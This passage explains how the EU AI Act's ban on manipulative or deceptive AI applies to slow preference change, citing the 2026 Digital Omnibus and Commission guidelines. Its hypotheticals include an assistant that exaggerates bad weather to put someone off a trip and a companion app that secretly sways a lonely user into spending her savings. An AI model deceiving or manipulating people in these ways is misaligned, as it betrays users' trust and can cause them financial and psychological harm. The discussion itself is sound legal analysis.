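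Governments could set a minimum standard, and the European Union has done so for manipulation. Its AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", as quoted in INNOQ's *Prohibited AI Practices*. The technique must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Under *Recital 29* of the Act, such harm includes serious effects on people's physical or psychological health or their finances. *Prohibited practices*, by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that a system is banned only if it meets all of these conditions.

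The AI Act's ban on manipulation still stands, with its wording unchanged by the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Omnibus, which amended the Act in July, added bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

The ban's wording does not exempt slow influence, but gradual preference change will usually fall outside it. A feed that openly shows a man crime clips is not clearly using a manipulative or deceptive technique. Once he loves them, he can make a well-informed decision to watch another. The harm is also unlikely to count as significant, especially if he is content. An assistant that exaggerates bad weather to put someone off a trip is being deceptive, but missing a holiday is probably not a serious enough harm for the ban to apply. The case would be much stronger against a companion app that secretly influenced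 a lonely user for months until she spent her savings on it.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* say that authorities should interpret the Act's bans narrowly, partly because fines can reach €35 million or, for companies, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is more. But the Commission expects companies to build safeguards against harmful manipulation into a chatbot before releasing it, and consumer protection law still applies to practices that the Act doesn't ban.

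If a company had thoroughly reshaped a person's wants, that person might never complain. Under the Act, anyone else with grounds to suspect a violation can complain, and the authorities can investigate without a complaint.
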